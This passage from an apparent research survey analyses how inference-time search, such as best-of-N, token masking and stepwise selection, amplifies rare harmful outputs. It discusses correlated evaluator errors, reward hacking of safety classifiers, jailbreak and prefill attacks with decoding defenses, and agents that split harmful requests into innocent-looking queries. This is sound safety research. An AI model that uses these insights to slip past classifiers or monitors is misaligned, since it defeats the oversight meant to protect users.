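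Independence does keep the classifier's misses from concentrating among the outputs the scorer rates highest. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are unsafe, but only one in 25 of those outscores the safe candidates, while the rest score like ordinary outputs. If the classifier misses 2% of both kinds, best-of-100 returns something unsafe about 0.1% of the time. If instead the classifier shares the scorer's weakness, and misses half of the high-scoring unsafe outputs and none of the others, its overall miss rate is still 2%. An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish it from the first classifier, but best-of-100 would return something unsafe 2% of the time.

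Adding more classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze a search that picks the candidate with the highest average rating from J evaluators. If each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

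Adding evaluators shrinks the first term, but the total never falls below ρσ². Under their assumptions, the evaluators overrate the winner of K candidates on average by at most √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of this error, plus any constant bias on that prompt. For K = 100 and one evaluator, this limit is 3.0σ plus the bias.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. At that correlation, using nine evaluators lowers Afrin and Shihab's limit for K = 100 from 3.0σ to 2.1σ, and adding more would not bring it below 1.9σ.

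Using a classifier from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges accept wrong answers when they make the same error themselves, especially when the answers come from a model by the same provider. But according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialized grading models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. These studies mostly concern judgments of quality or correctness, so the correlations for safety judgments could be higher or lower.

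The evidence is more promising for combining checks that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that the pair resisted attacks better than either alone. For the server agent, a check could run each command on a copy of the server and then look for the backups, which would depend very little on any model's interpretation of the command.

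When the scorer and every classifier share an error, only a limit on selection, such as a cap on N, still restricts how often the harmful output appears until someone finds the error. Afrin and Shihab proved that the evaluators' ratings cannot reveal such an error, because the evaluators agree with one another. Finding it requires an outside check, such as human review or a test that runs the output.

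### What a filter leaves unprotected

A safety filter removes the outputs it flags. It does not by itself preserve the proposer's other dispositions, because the scorer can still favor any output that passes.

Suppose that in 40% of samples the cautious server agent from the previous section asks the owner what it may remove, and that in the rest it almost always clears the cache. A perfect classifier allows both actions and blocks every command that deletes the backups. If the scorer counts gigabytes freed, asking scores zero, so best-of-10 asks only when all ten candidates do. The agent then asks for permission about 0.01% of the time instead of 40%, even though the classifier has made no mistake.

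The same can happen to refusals, warnings and admissions of uncertainty. A filter for dangerous content would neither block nor protect these. A developer could train a classifier to reject answers that lack them, but would have to know in advance which habits matter and when. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass would keep the server agent asking in roughly 40% of cases, but would give up the higher scores that search was meant to find.

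## What does restricting which tokens the model may write achieve?

A step classifier judges text that the proposer has already written, while constrained decoding limits which tokens the proposer can write at each position. Forbidden outputs have zero probability, so the search can't produce one even with a faulty scorer or a huge number of candidates. But the usual way of enforcing a constraint can also make a permitted output hundreds of times more likely than it was without the constraint.

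### How masking works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a procedure called masking, constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so they add up to 1 again. If the allowed tokens had a combined probability of 40%, each becomes 2.5 times as likely.

A hard constraint rules tokens out completely. It can be a grammar (rules that define every valid output, such as the syntax of a programming language), a schema (a description of the fields a structured record must contain) or an allow-list of actions. With a grammar, a parser permits a token only if the text could still become a valid output after the token is added. Grammars can be very restrictive. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that their grammars for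 molecule design and program synthesis typically permitted between 1 and 20 of the model's more than 128,000 tokens.

A soft constraint only shifts the probabilities, for example toward tokens that a safer model prefers or that lead to a higher predicted reward. SITAlign works this way. InferenceGuard's retry is a hard constraint, since it bars tokens from failed attempts.

### Why masking distorts the output

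Suppose the server agent chooses between three two-token commands: "list directories" (70% probability), "delete cache" (29.9%) and "delete backups" (0.1%). Another program is using the cache, so the developer forbids "delete cache" but forgets to forbid "delete backups".

One way to enforce the constraint is to let the agent write whole commands and discard every "delete cache". The other two commands keep their relative odds of 70 to 0.1, so the agent deletes the backups 0.14% of the time.

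Masking gives a very different result. The agent writes "delete" as its first token 30% of the time, which the mask permits because "delete backups" is still a valid command. At the second token, the mask removes "cache" and leaves only "backups".

| Command | Proposer | Discard invalid commands | Mask each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| list directories | 70% | 99.86% | 70% |
| delete cache | 29.9% | 0% | 0% |
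| delete backups | 0.1% | 0.14% | 30% |

The agent now deletes the backups 300 times as often as before, even with only one sample and no scorer. If best-of-16 selection is by gigabytes freed, the agent deletes them 99.7% of the time with masking and 2.3% with discarding.

Discarding invalid outputs is a form of threshold selection, so its amplification factor is at most 1 divided by the share of valid outputs, or about 1.4 here. Masking has no such limit because it rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens at every position, and the rescaling factors multiply.

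Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the problem by asking Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Only 30% of the outputs then ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to become 00000. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion affects speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

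### Correcting the distortion

To get the same result as discarding, the system must give each next token a weight of

p(token) · c(token),

where p is the proposer's probability for the token and c is the chance that the proposer, continuing freely from there, would end up with a valid output. Masking treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the server example, c is 1 after "list" but only 0.0033 after "delete", so the correct weights are 0.7 and 0.001.

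Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical, so Park and colleagues estimate it with a method called ASAp. It starts by assuming that c is 1, as masking does. After each sample, it adds up the probability of the forbidden tokens along the way and lowers its estimates to match. They proved that the estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them. The proof relies on a finite set of outputs holding nearly all of the proposer's probability, and on the method eventually exploring that whole set.

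The first sample is still an ordinary masked one, with a 30% chance of deleting the backups. An agent would therefore need to learn the correction from commands it does not run. Convergence can also be slow. On some tasks, Park and colleagues saw hardly any improvement in KL divergence after 2,000 samples. The speed of convergence can greatly affect accuracy. On one programming task where ASAp converged quickly, it produced 1,588 correct programs in 2,000 samples, while masking produced only 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to stay closer to the correct distribution, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363.

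Parys and colleagues avoid biased early samples by letting the proposer write freely and discarding invalid outputs. Their method also records every forbidden continuation it passes, so that it never tries it again. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned questions into database queries, this method got 57.8% right, compared with 52.5% for masking, and needed 1.11 attempts per query. Discarding invalid outputs without keeping a record did about as well but needed 2.06 attempts.

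*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) presents another method, which improves samples over repeated random steps, much as QAlign does. In the same test, this method got 56.9% right with ten steps per query. Exact methods still need many attempts when the proposer seldom writes anything valid. On one software-testing task, none of them got 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts.

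A faster option is to train a small model to predict c. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained one on 1,000 free outputs per grammar, using information the parser already tracks. Across 14 grammars, the simpler of their two main versions took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full database-query grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes per sample. The trained correction also reduced the average KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's.

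That measurement doesn't show whether the correction controls rare outputs. Özgü and colleagues compared probabilities only among the valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 samples from the proposer. An output with a base probability of one in a million would almost never appear in those samples, even if masking had made it common.

### An action list limits behavior, but a format leaves content open

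If the developer permits only three commands (list directories, clear the cache and ask the owner), the agent can't issue a command to delete the backups, even with 1,000 candidates and a scorer that counts gigabytes. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the deletion was or how well a classifier would recognize it.

This works only if the list is narrow. If it includes "delete" followed by any file path, the agent can still delete the backups. Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as when an agent moves the backups into a temporary folder and then empties it. And the scorer can still rate one permitted action above another, so best-of-10 would still almost eliminate the cautious agent's habit of asking first. A constraint that permits no refusal can suppress a trained disposition altogether, so the list should include ways to decline and to ask a person.

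The server can enforce the same list by rejecting any command that isn't on it. This is safer than relying on the mask alone because it also covers commands that reach the server by another route. If the agent draws a new command after each rejection, this method also avoids the distortion that masking causes.

A constraint on form gives much weaker protection. For example, a schema that requires a command name and a file path would still allow a request to delete the backups. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that a schema fixes the shape of a function call but doesn't correct the model's choice of function.

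In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that enforcing a schema on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong, which software checking only the format would accept, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

### How much accuracy a format costs

Agents usually issue actions as structured records, so a format that makes the proposer less accurate affects every candidate in a search. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help on classification, where they limit the possible answers. Later work disputed the size and cause of the effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences between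 the tests may explain some of the earlier losses.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Three commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

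Masking did cause one large failure. When the researchers forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer in XML, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points. It often wrote a placeholder saying it would solve the problem, but never did the calculation. The same model did slightly better than normal when they enforced JSON instead. Lee and colleagues suspect its training had covered structured output only in JSON.

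*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a different split between the effect of asking for JSON and the effect of enforcing it. On three open models, asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing lowered it by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. One early result had looked much worse, but only because the test had cut off the model's reasoning. The loss clearly varies between models, so a developer needs to measure it on the one in use. All of these tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

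The model can avoid most of the loss by reasoning in ordinary text before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Ray also recommends applying the constraint late. For an agent, this means applying the mask only to the final command. The limit on its actions is just as strict, because its reasoning has no effect on the server until it issues a command.

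### Tilting token probabilities toward safety

A developer who can't list the acceptable outputs can still use a soft constraint. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each answer, they considered only tokens that ranked high in both models and gave each the value

p + 3(p′ − p),

where p is the original model's probability and p′ the safer copy's. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 5%, while the copy gives them 10% and 70%. Their values are then −1.3 and 2.0, so the answer begins with "Sorry". After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

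SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six kinds of attack on Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, from 40–100% to at most 9%. It also lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, and slowed generation by 3–7%.

The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the answer contained a refusal phrase, but in 31 of 250 responses the model refused and then complied. Still, GPT-4's ratings of the answers' harmfulness also fell sharply, so the protection was not just a result of the counting method.

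Influencing only the first tokens doesn't help if the answer has already started badly. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested models on answers whose opening an attacker had already written. Their method, SSD, uses a small safety-trained model throughout the answer and regularly checks how often the small model agrees with the combined system. When agreement is low, SSD gives the small model more influence. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when attackers wrote the first 20 tokens.

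| Method | Attack success | False refusals | Helpfulness (1–5) | School mathematics | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.2% | 20.0% | 4.15 | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| SafeDecoding | 34.6% | 28.4% | 3.87 | 14.6% | 1.03 |
| SSD | 5.8% | 20.8% | 4.08 | 13.7% | 0.89 |

SSD blocked most of these attacks while refusing few extra harmless requests, but it reduced mathematical accuracy. The loss was larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. The attack resembles stepwise search, where the proposer continues from text that the scorer has selected. A defense limited to the first two tokens would give little protection once that text had become unsafe.

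*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to leave safe answers unchanged. A small network estimates the probability V that the finished answer will be safe, and the system rejects any next token for which V falls below a threshold t. It draws new tokens until one passes or, if a whole batch fails, takes the token with the highest V.

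If V is exact and every prompt has the same probability s of a safe answer, the filter interferes with at most

t/(1 − t) · (1 − s)/s

of the answers that would have been safe anyway. With t = 0.3 and s = 0.9, that is 4.8%. Because real estimates of V contain errors, the researchers set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

On three datasets, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. But the settings that produced these results allowed the filter to interfere with 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers, respectively. The same Llama model labeled the training data and graded the results, so the test could miss any harmful answers that the model consistently misjudges.

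None of these experiments combined the safety method with a search for the best task score. A soft constraint makes harmful outputs rarer but still possible, so it also needs a limit on selection, as a step classifier does.

### Which searches can use hard limits

Hard limits suit tasks where a developer can describe every acceptable action in advance, such as routing a support request, filling in a form or choosing among tested maintenance commands. A search can then compare thousands of plans without issuing a forbidden command, and it loses little if the allowed actions include the useful ones.

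Some tasks allow a wider choice within a restricted language. A grammar could permit only database queries that read data, and exclude every function that changes it. The agent could still answer many kinds of questions but couldn't alter a record. Private data would need separate protection, because a valid query could reveal it.

Open-ended research and general programming don't fit this approach, because much of their value comes from outputs that nobody could have listed. If the correct repair to a server isn't on the list, sampling more candidates won't find it. AlphaEvolve would lose most of its value if it could write only programs its developers had already approved. A grammar that accepts any valid Python program would preserve that value, but it would also accept a program that deletes the backups.

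A coding agent can still work under hard limits on where its programs run and what they can reach. For example, the developer can run the programs on a copy of the server with no access to the backups. This prevents damage during the search, but the finished program may still do harm once someone runs it on the real server.

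## Do the protections survive when selection is repeated over many steps?

Most of the limits described so far apply to a single choice. An agent that searches before every command may make fifty choices in one task, and a block-by-block search makes one every few tokens. A hard constraint works equally well at every step, but the amplification that other limits allow at each step compounds. How much this matters depends on whether the harm comes from one rare step or from a series of ordinary ones.

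### One rare step or many ordinary ones

If a search applies best-of-N at each of T steps, no option becomes more than N times as likely as it was in its context. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so no sequence becomes more than Nᵀ times as likely.

This is less alarming if a single step does the harm, because the upper limit on the risk then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Let p be the highest base probability of that step in any context. The search takes it with probability at most N·p at each step, and so at most T·N·p over a run of T steps. With p at one in a million, N = 16 and T = 50, the limit is 0.08%, compared with 0.005% without search.

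A harmful plan made of unremarkable steps is a much worse case. Suppose the plan takes ten steps, each with a base probability of 1/16, so the proposer produces it about once in 1.1 trillion runs. If the scorer ranks each of these steps first, best-of-16 takes a step whenever it is among the 16 candidates. The probability of this is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or 64%, for each step, and about 1.2% for all ten. Selection therefore makes each step about ten times as likely and the whole plan about 13 billion times as likely.

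A likelihood cutoff of 1% would let every one of these steps through, and a classifier that judged each step alone might too. But the scorer has to favor the early steps. A score that recognizes only the finished plan gives the search no guidance on the first nine choices, whereas a value estimate is designed to reward early progress.

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes harm of this kind in agents that look up documents before answering. Such an agent can split a harmful request into innocent-looking queries and then combine the results. To collect examples, the researchers ran a tree search in which a language model rated each step for stealth and for progress toward a harmful answer. The work shows that search can find such sequences, but because the scorer was designed to reward harm, it doesn't show how often a search using an ordinary task scorer would select them.

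### Choosing among steps or among whole plans

The same rules protect far better when a search applies them once, to complete plans. The table uses the same ten-step plan and assumes that the scorer prefers both the plan and each of its steps.

| Rule | Chance of the plan, rule applied at each step | Chance of the plan, rule applied once to whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
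| Best-of-2 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in 550 billion |
| Best-of-16 | 1.2% | 1 in 69 billion |
| Best-of-100 | 98% | 1 in 11 billion |
| Quantilization, top 10% | 0.9% | 1 in 110 billion |
| First to pass, when half pass | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 550 billion |

Both versions of best-of-16 write 160 steps in total. Best-of-N over whole plans would need an N of about 14 billion to give the plan a 1.2% chance. We can therefore infer little from N about how strongly a search selects unless we also know how many times it chooses.

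A developer can limit the whole run by limiting the product of the caps at each step. An overall cap of 16 allows one best-of-16 choice, two best-of-4 choices or four best-of-2 choices, with a single sample at each remaining step. Quantilization can spread its selection more evenly across steps. For an overall cap of 10 over ten steps, each step can choose at random from the top 79% of options, rejecting only about the worst fifth.

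With thresholds, the overall limit depends on what share of options pass at each step. If 90% pass at each of nine steps and 0.1% pass at the tenth, the overall limit is about 2,600, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth step.

Applying a threshold to whole plans instead of to each step helps only if the new threshold is less strict. Suppose a plan has ten steps and half the options pass at each step, regardless of the earlier steps. Rejecting failing options at each step then gives the same distribution as rejecting every plan that contains a failing step. Both methods make each passing plan 1,024 times as likely, but stepwise rejection takes about 20 step draws, while whole-plan rejection takes about 1,024 plan draws. If the pass rate depends on earlier steps, stepwise rejection can distort the distribution, as masking does.

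### Selecting block by block

Beirami and colleagues analyzed how far block-by-block selection moves the output distribution. Each block is a best-of-N choice in its own context, so the KL bound for a single choice applies to it. The bounds for successive blocks add, which gives

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × [ln N − (N − 1)/N].

Ten best-of-16 choices can therefore reach a total divergence of 18.4 nats. This bound holds for any scorer. The average covers the answers that the search produces, so a scorer that favors long answers also raises the bound. Cohen and colleagues recommend a budget for the total divergence over a per-token average, and such a budget accounts for this growth.

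*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* found that block-by-block selection reached the same reward as best-of-K over whole answers with up to ten times fewer candidates. Block-by-block selection can also show the user each block as soon as the search chooses it, while whole-answer selection must wait for every candidate to finish.

But using fewer samples makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose choosing among 4 continuations for each 32-token block of a 256-token answer earns the same reward as choosing among 40 whole answers. The limit on KL divergence rises from 2.7 to 5.1 nats, and the limit on amplification rises from 40 to 65,536. Users would see answers of similar quality, but the blockwise method's guaranteed protection against rare outputs would be more than 1,000 times weaker.

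Repeated selection also weakens guarantees about safety filters. One of the bounds in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* depends only on how much more probable selection makes the chosen output, on average. Suppose one in a million of the outputs that pass the filter is unsafe. A single best-of-16 choice makes the chosen output up to 8.3 times as probable on average, and the bound limits the risk of choosing an unsafe output to about 0.27%. Over ten choices, the average factor can reach 1.5 billion, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

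### How small scoring errors accumulate

Repeated selection also compounds the scorer's mistakes, even small ones. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies searches that sample each step in proportion to its base probability times its estimated value. In one example, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the aim is to avoid c. The correct search would write a and b equally often. The value estimate is accurate except that it slightly overrates any text ending in a.

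If it overrates such text by 10%, the search writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The error is hardly noticeable in one letter, but it makes a string of 100 a's about 100 times as likely as it should be. After 10,000 letters, the strings the search writes hardly overlap with those it should write.

In a second example, the value estimate is correct but arrives one step late. It can't help choose the current step, but it can reveal that the previous one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore designed VGB, a method that moves at random through a tree of partial texts, adding a step or erasing the last one. They set the probabilities so that, in the long run, finished texts appear in the intended proportions even if the value estimates for unfinished texts are somewhat wrong. VGB did better than ordinary stepwise sampling at generating balanced brackets and Python test cases.

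Backtracking of this kind corrects errors in the scores of partial texts, but if a harmful plan scores highly as a finished text, VGB will still tend to produce it. VGB also doesn't keep the search close to the proposer. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a target distribution can make every step at most twice as likely as it is under the proposer and still make some complete outputs 2ᴴ times as likely, where H is the number of steps. They treat this as an advantage, because sampling step by step can reach such a target with exponentially less work than sampling whole outputs.

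### When selected steps change the context

The limit T·N·p on the chance of at least one bad step holds only if p is high enough for every context the search reaches. Testers usually estimate p from contexts the proposer reaches without selection, but selected steps can lead to very different ones, such as the server agent's transcript full of careless deletions.

Suppose testers measure p, the probability of the harmful step, at one in a million. Best-of-16 over ten steps then seems to limit the risk to 0.016%. But if the first nine selections produce a transcript in which the harmful step has a probability of 1%, best-of-16 can select it 15% of the time at the tenth step. Even without selection at that step, the risk would be 1%, which is 10,000 times the measured value.

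A model's error rate can depend heavily on the last few tokens, as an experiment in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows. The researchers collected texts in which a language model had just made a mistake and removed the final, wrong token. When the model continued from there, it was right 33% of the time. Erasing four more tokens before continuing raised this to 59%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. The low starting figure was expected because the researchers picked texts on which the model had failed. The experiment measured correctness and did not involve text chosen by a selection rule, but it suggests that returning to an earlier point can restore much of a model's normal performance.

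Choosing among complete runs avoids the problem. The proposer writes each candidate run without selection between steps, so it continues only from its own earlier steps. If 0.1% of such runs delete the backups, best-of-16 over complete runs deletes them at most 1.6% of the time, however the agent's behavior changes during a run. Testers can also measure that 0.1% directly by running the agent without search. But the system must carry out sixteen complete runs on copies of the server before it can choose one.

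A developer who needs stepwise search can test for context shift separately by saving the transcripts that searches produce and sampling the proposer once from each. If the proposer behaves worse from these transcripts than from ordinary ones, the shift is contributing to the risk.

### What experiments with agents have measured

Several experiments have compared a safety-trained model with the same model inside an agent. Their results are mixed, and none of them varied the selection rule.

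*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five science agents on 50 harmful chemistry requests. A request counted as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, relative to the model alone.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
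|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 2% on its own to 72% inside DrugAgent. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. When the requests were direct, GPT-6-Luna did no worse inside any of the agents than on its own. But under an attack that kept rewriting the request in response to the model's answers, its failure rate rose from 2% on its own to between 8% and 30% inside the agents.

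That attack is a search over requests, while the selection rules choose among outputs. The researchers also do not know whether the changes came from the agents' instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports much smaller average effects in 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Safety scores fell by 0.8 points under each of two common scaffold designs, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents. They fell by 7.3 points under a third design, which splits a task among separate model calls and merges the answers.

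Much of that larger drop may come from the test format. The third design usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, and changing a question's format can by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The average also combines opposite effects, since on the same sycophancy questions the third design lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

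For agents that look up documents, the retrieved text seems to have mattered more than the number of steps. Shen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 19.1% of harmful requests when used alone and 27.3% as an agent that could search repeatedly. A simpler system that looked up the user's request once and then answered had a rate of 42.1%. Qwen2.5 showed the same order, with 45.9% alone, 52.1% as an agent and 61.8% with a single lookup.

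Whether an agent refuses also depends on the options it is given. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task when they ran as agents without a safety check or a way to refuse. With an explicit safety check and the option to refuse, both refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of harmless ones. The initial zero refusal rate partly reflects the lack of a refusal option, so it does not show that long runs make a model less cautious.

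Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to isolating the effect of selection. Qiu and colleagues compared several forms of search on the same model, but a safety classifier scored the outputs, which were at most 32 tokens long. Khattar and colleagues varied both the number of candidates and the selection rule over many steps, but they used a robot model rather than a language model trained to refuse.

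A direct test would change only the selection method and keep the model, agent software and tasks the same. It would count refusals and harmful actions with single samples, with best-of-16 at every step and with best-of-16 over complete runs. A scorer that rewards task success would make the selections. Without such a test, the case that stepwise selection erodes trained behavior rests on mathematics and indirect evidence.

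### When training moves the reference point

Every limit in this area is relative to the proposer's base distribution, and developers sometimes train the proposer on the results of search. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) train a model so that a single sample resembles the best of N samples from the original. Users then get much of the benefit of search without having to draw N samples.

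Selection compounds when it is repeated, as when a developer repeatedly trains student models on quantilized outputs. Taking the best of N samples from a best-of-N distribution is equivalent to taking the best of N² samples from the original distribution. M rounds are equivalent to best-of-Nᴹ, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

When a model is trained over successive rounds on the same kind of output, the KL divergences of the separate rounds don't add up to its divergence from the original model. With continuous scores, each best-of-2 round moves the model 0.19 nats from its predecessor. The sum over ten rounds is 1.9 nats, but the actual divergence from the original is 5.9 nats. Divergences do add over the successive steps of a single output.

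Sessa and colleagues use a moving anchor, a reference model that gradually follows the model being trained. In their experiments with Gemma 7B, the score kept rising while the divergence from the original model rose steadily. They present this as an advantage because the developer does not have to decide in advance how far the model may move. An additional penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed the drift, but because the anchor also moves, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the model can drift.

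Suppose ten such rounds raise a harmful output's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000. A later best-of-16 search can then return it about 1.6% of the time without exceeding its cap of a 16-fold increase in probability. A likelihood penalty or a quantilizer that uses the new model as its reference would also start from a probability 1,000 times higher than the original.

Balashankar and colleagues' InfAlign instead trains the proposer for a selection procedure known in advance. It converts scores to percentiles, reshapes them to suit the procedure, and then applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For best-of-4, the reshaped score gives most of its weight to the best outputs, since the search will discard the rest. This raised the win rate after selection by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization, compared with the best existing methods. Training that is nearly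 optimal for single samples was suboptimal when a search chose among several.

The same method can prepare a model for hostile selection, where an attacker samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer (worst-of-N). Balashankar and colleagues reshaped the score to give most weight to the worst outputs, and improved the win rate under worst-of-4 by up to 5%. This is one of the few approaches that changes the rare outputs themselves instead of limiting how often a search finds them. It depends on a scorer that recognizes those outputs as bad, so it would not help with outputs that a faulty scorer overrates.

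InfAlign's KL penalty applies to the trained model before selection, not to the outputs that users see after it. If training makes an output 5 times as likely and best-of-16 follows, the output can become up to 80 times as likely as it was under the original model. A developer can track this increase by saving the original model and comparing probabilities with that model's instead of the latest version's. Safety test results for the original model do not apply to the new one, so the developer also has to repeat the tests after each round of training, with the search switched on.

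## How much capability is lost by keeping search close to the model?

How much capability a search limit loses depends mostly on coverage, the probability the proposer assigns to good answers. If each sample is good with probability p, a search needs 1/p samples on average to find a good one. A search capped at N candidates finds an answer with p = 1/N about 63% of the time, an answer ten times rarer about 10% of the time, and an answer a hundred times rarer about 1% of the time.

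### Why the loss depends on the task

Suppose the server agent works through two queues of 100 faults each, and a test shows exactly whether a repair worked. For each fault in the first queue, 20% of the agent's samples are correct repairs. In the second queue, the agent always repairs 20 of the faults, and for each of the other 80 it proposes a correct repair once in 1,000 samples. With one sample per fault, the agent fixes about 20 faults in either queue.

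| Candidates per fault | Repairs in the first queue | Repairs in the second queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 59 | 20 |
| 16 | 97 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Compared with an unlimited search, a cap of 16 loses 3 repairs in the first queue and 79 in the second. The agent's single-sample accuracy is the same in both queues, so it does not predict this difference.

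Real sets of problems usually contain both kinds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that on any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averages over a benchmark improve much more slowly, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The paper found a similar spread of success rates when attackers repeatedly tried harmful prompts on leading models. Making many attempts therefore finds rare failures of safety training as well as rare solutions.

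### What repeated sampling adds

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one sample was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On competition programming, a small Gemma model solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, but the Pythia models solved none with 10,000.

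Most of the benefit of drawing more samples disappears without an exact way to check answers. A small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Capping the search at 100 samples would have lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points with a perfect checker and about 1 point without one.

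*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) attributes this gap to selection by vote. A vote returns the model's most common answer, so a correct answer that remains less common than a wrong one loses no matter how many samples the system draws.

### Large budgets with newer models

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 45% at least once in 16 runs and 46% in 32. Another 100 attempts at ten of the unsolved problems produced no solutions. Newer models have overtaken these scores, but limiting GPT-5 to 16 runs would have lowered its score on this test by only about one percentage point.

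Much larger searches can improve results in programming contests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) compared four models on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, with up to 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. Only gpt-oss-120b had the potential to reach a gold-medal score, and it needed a budget of that size.

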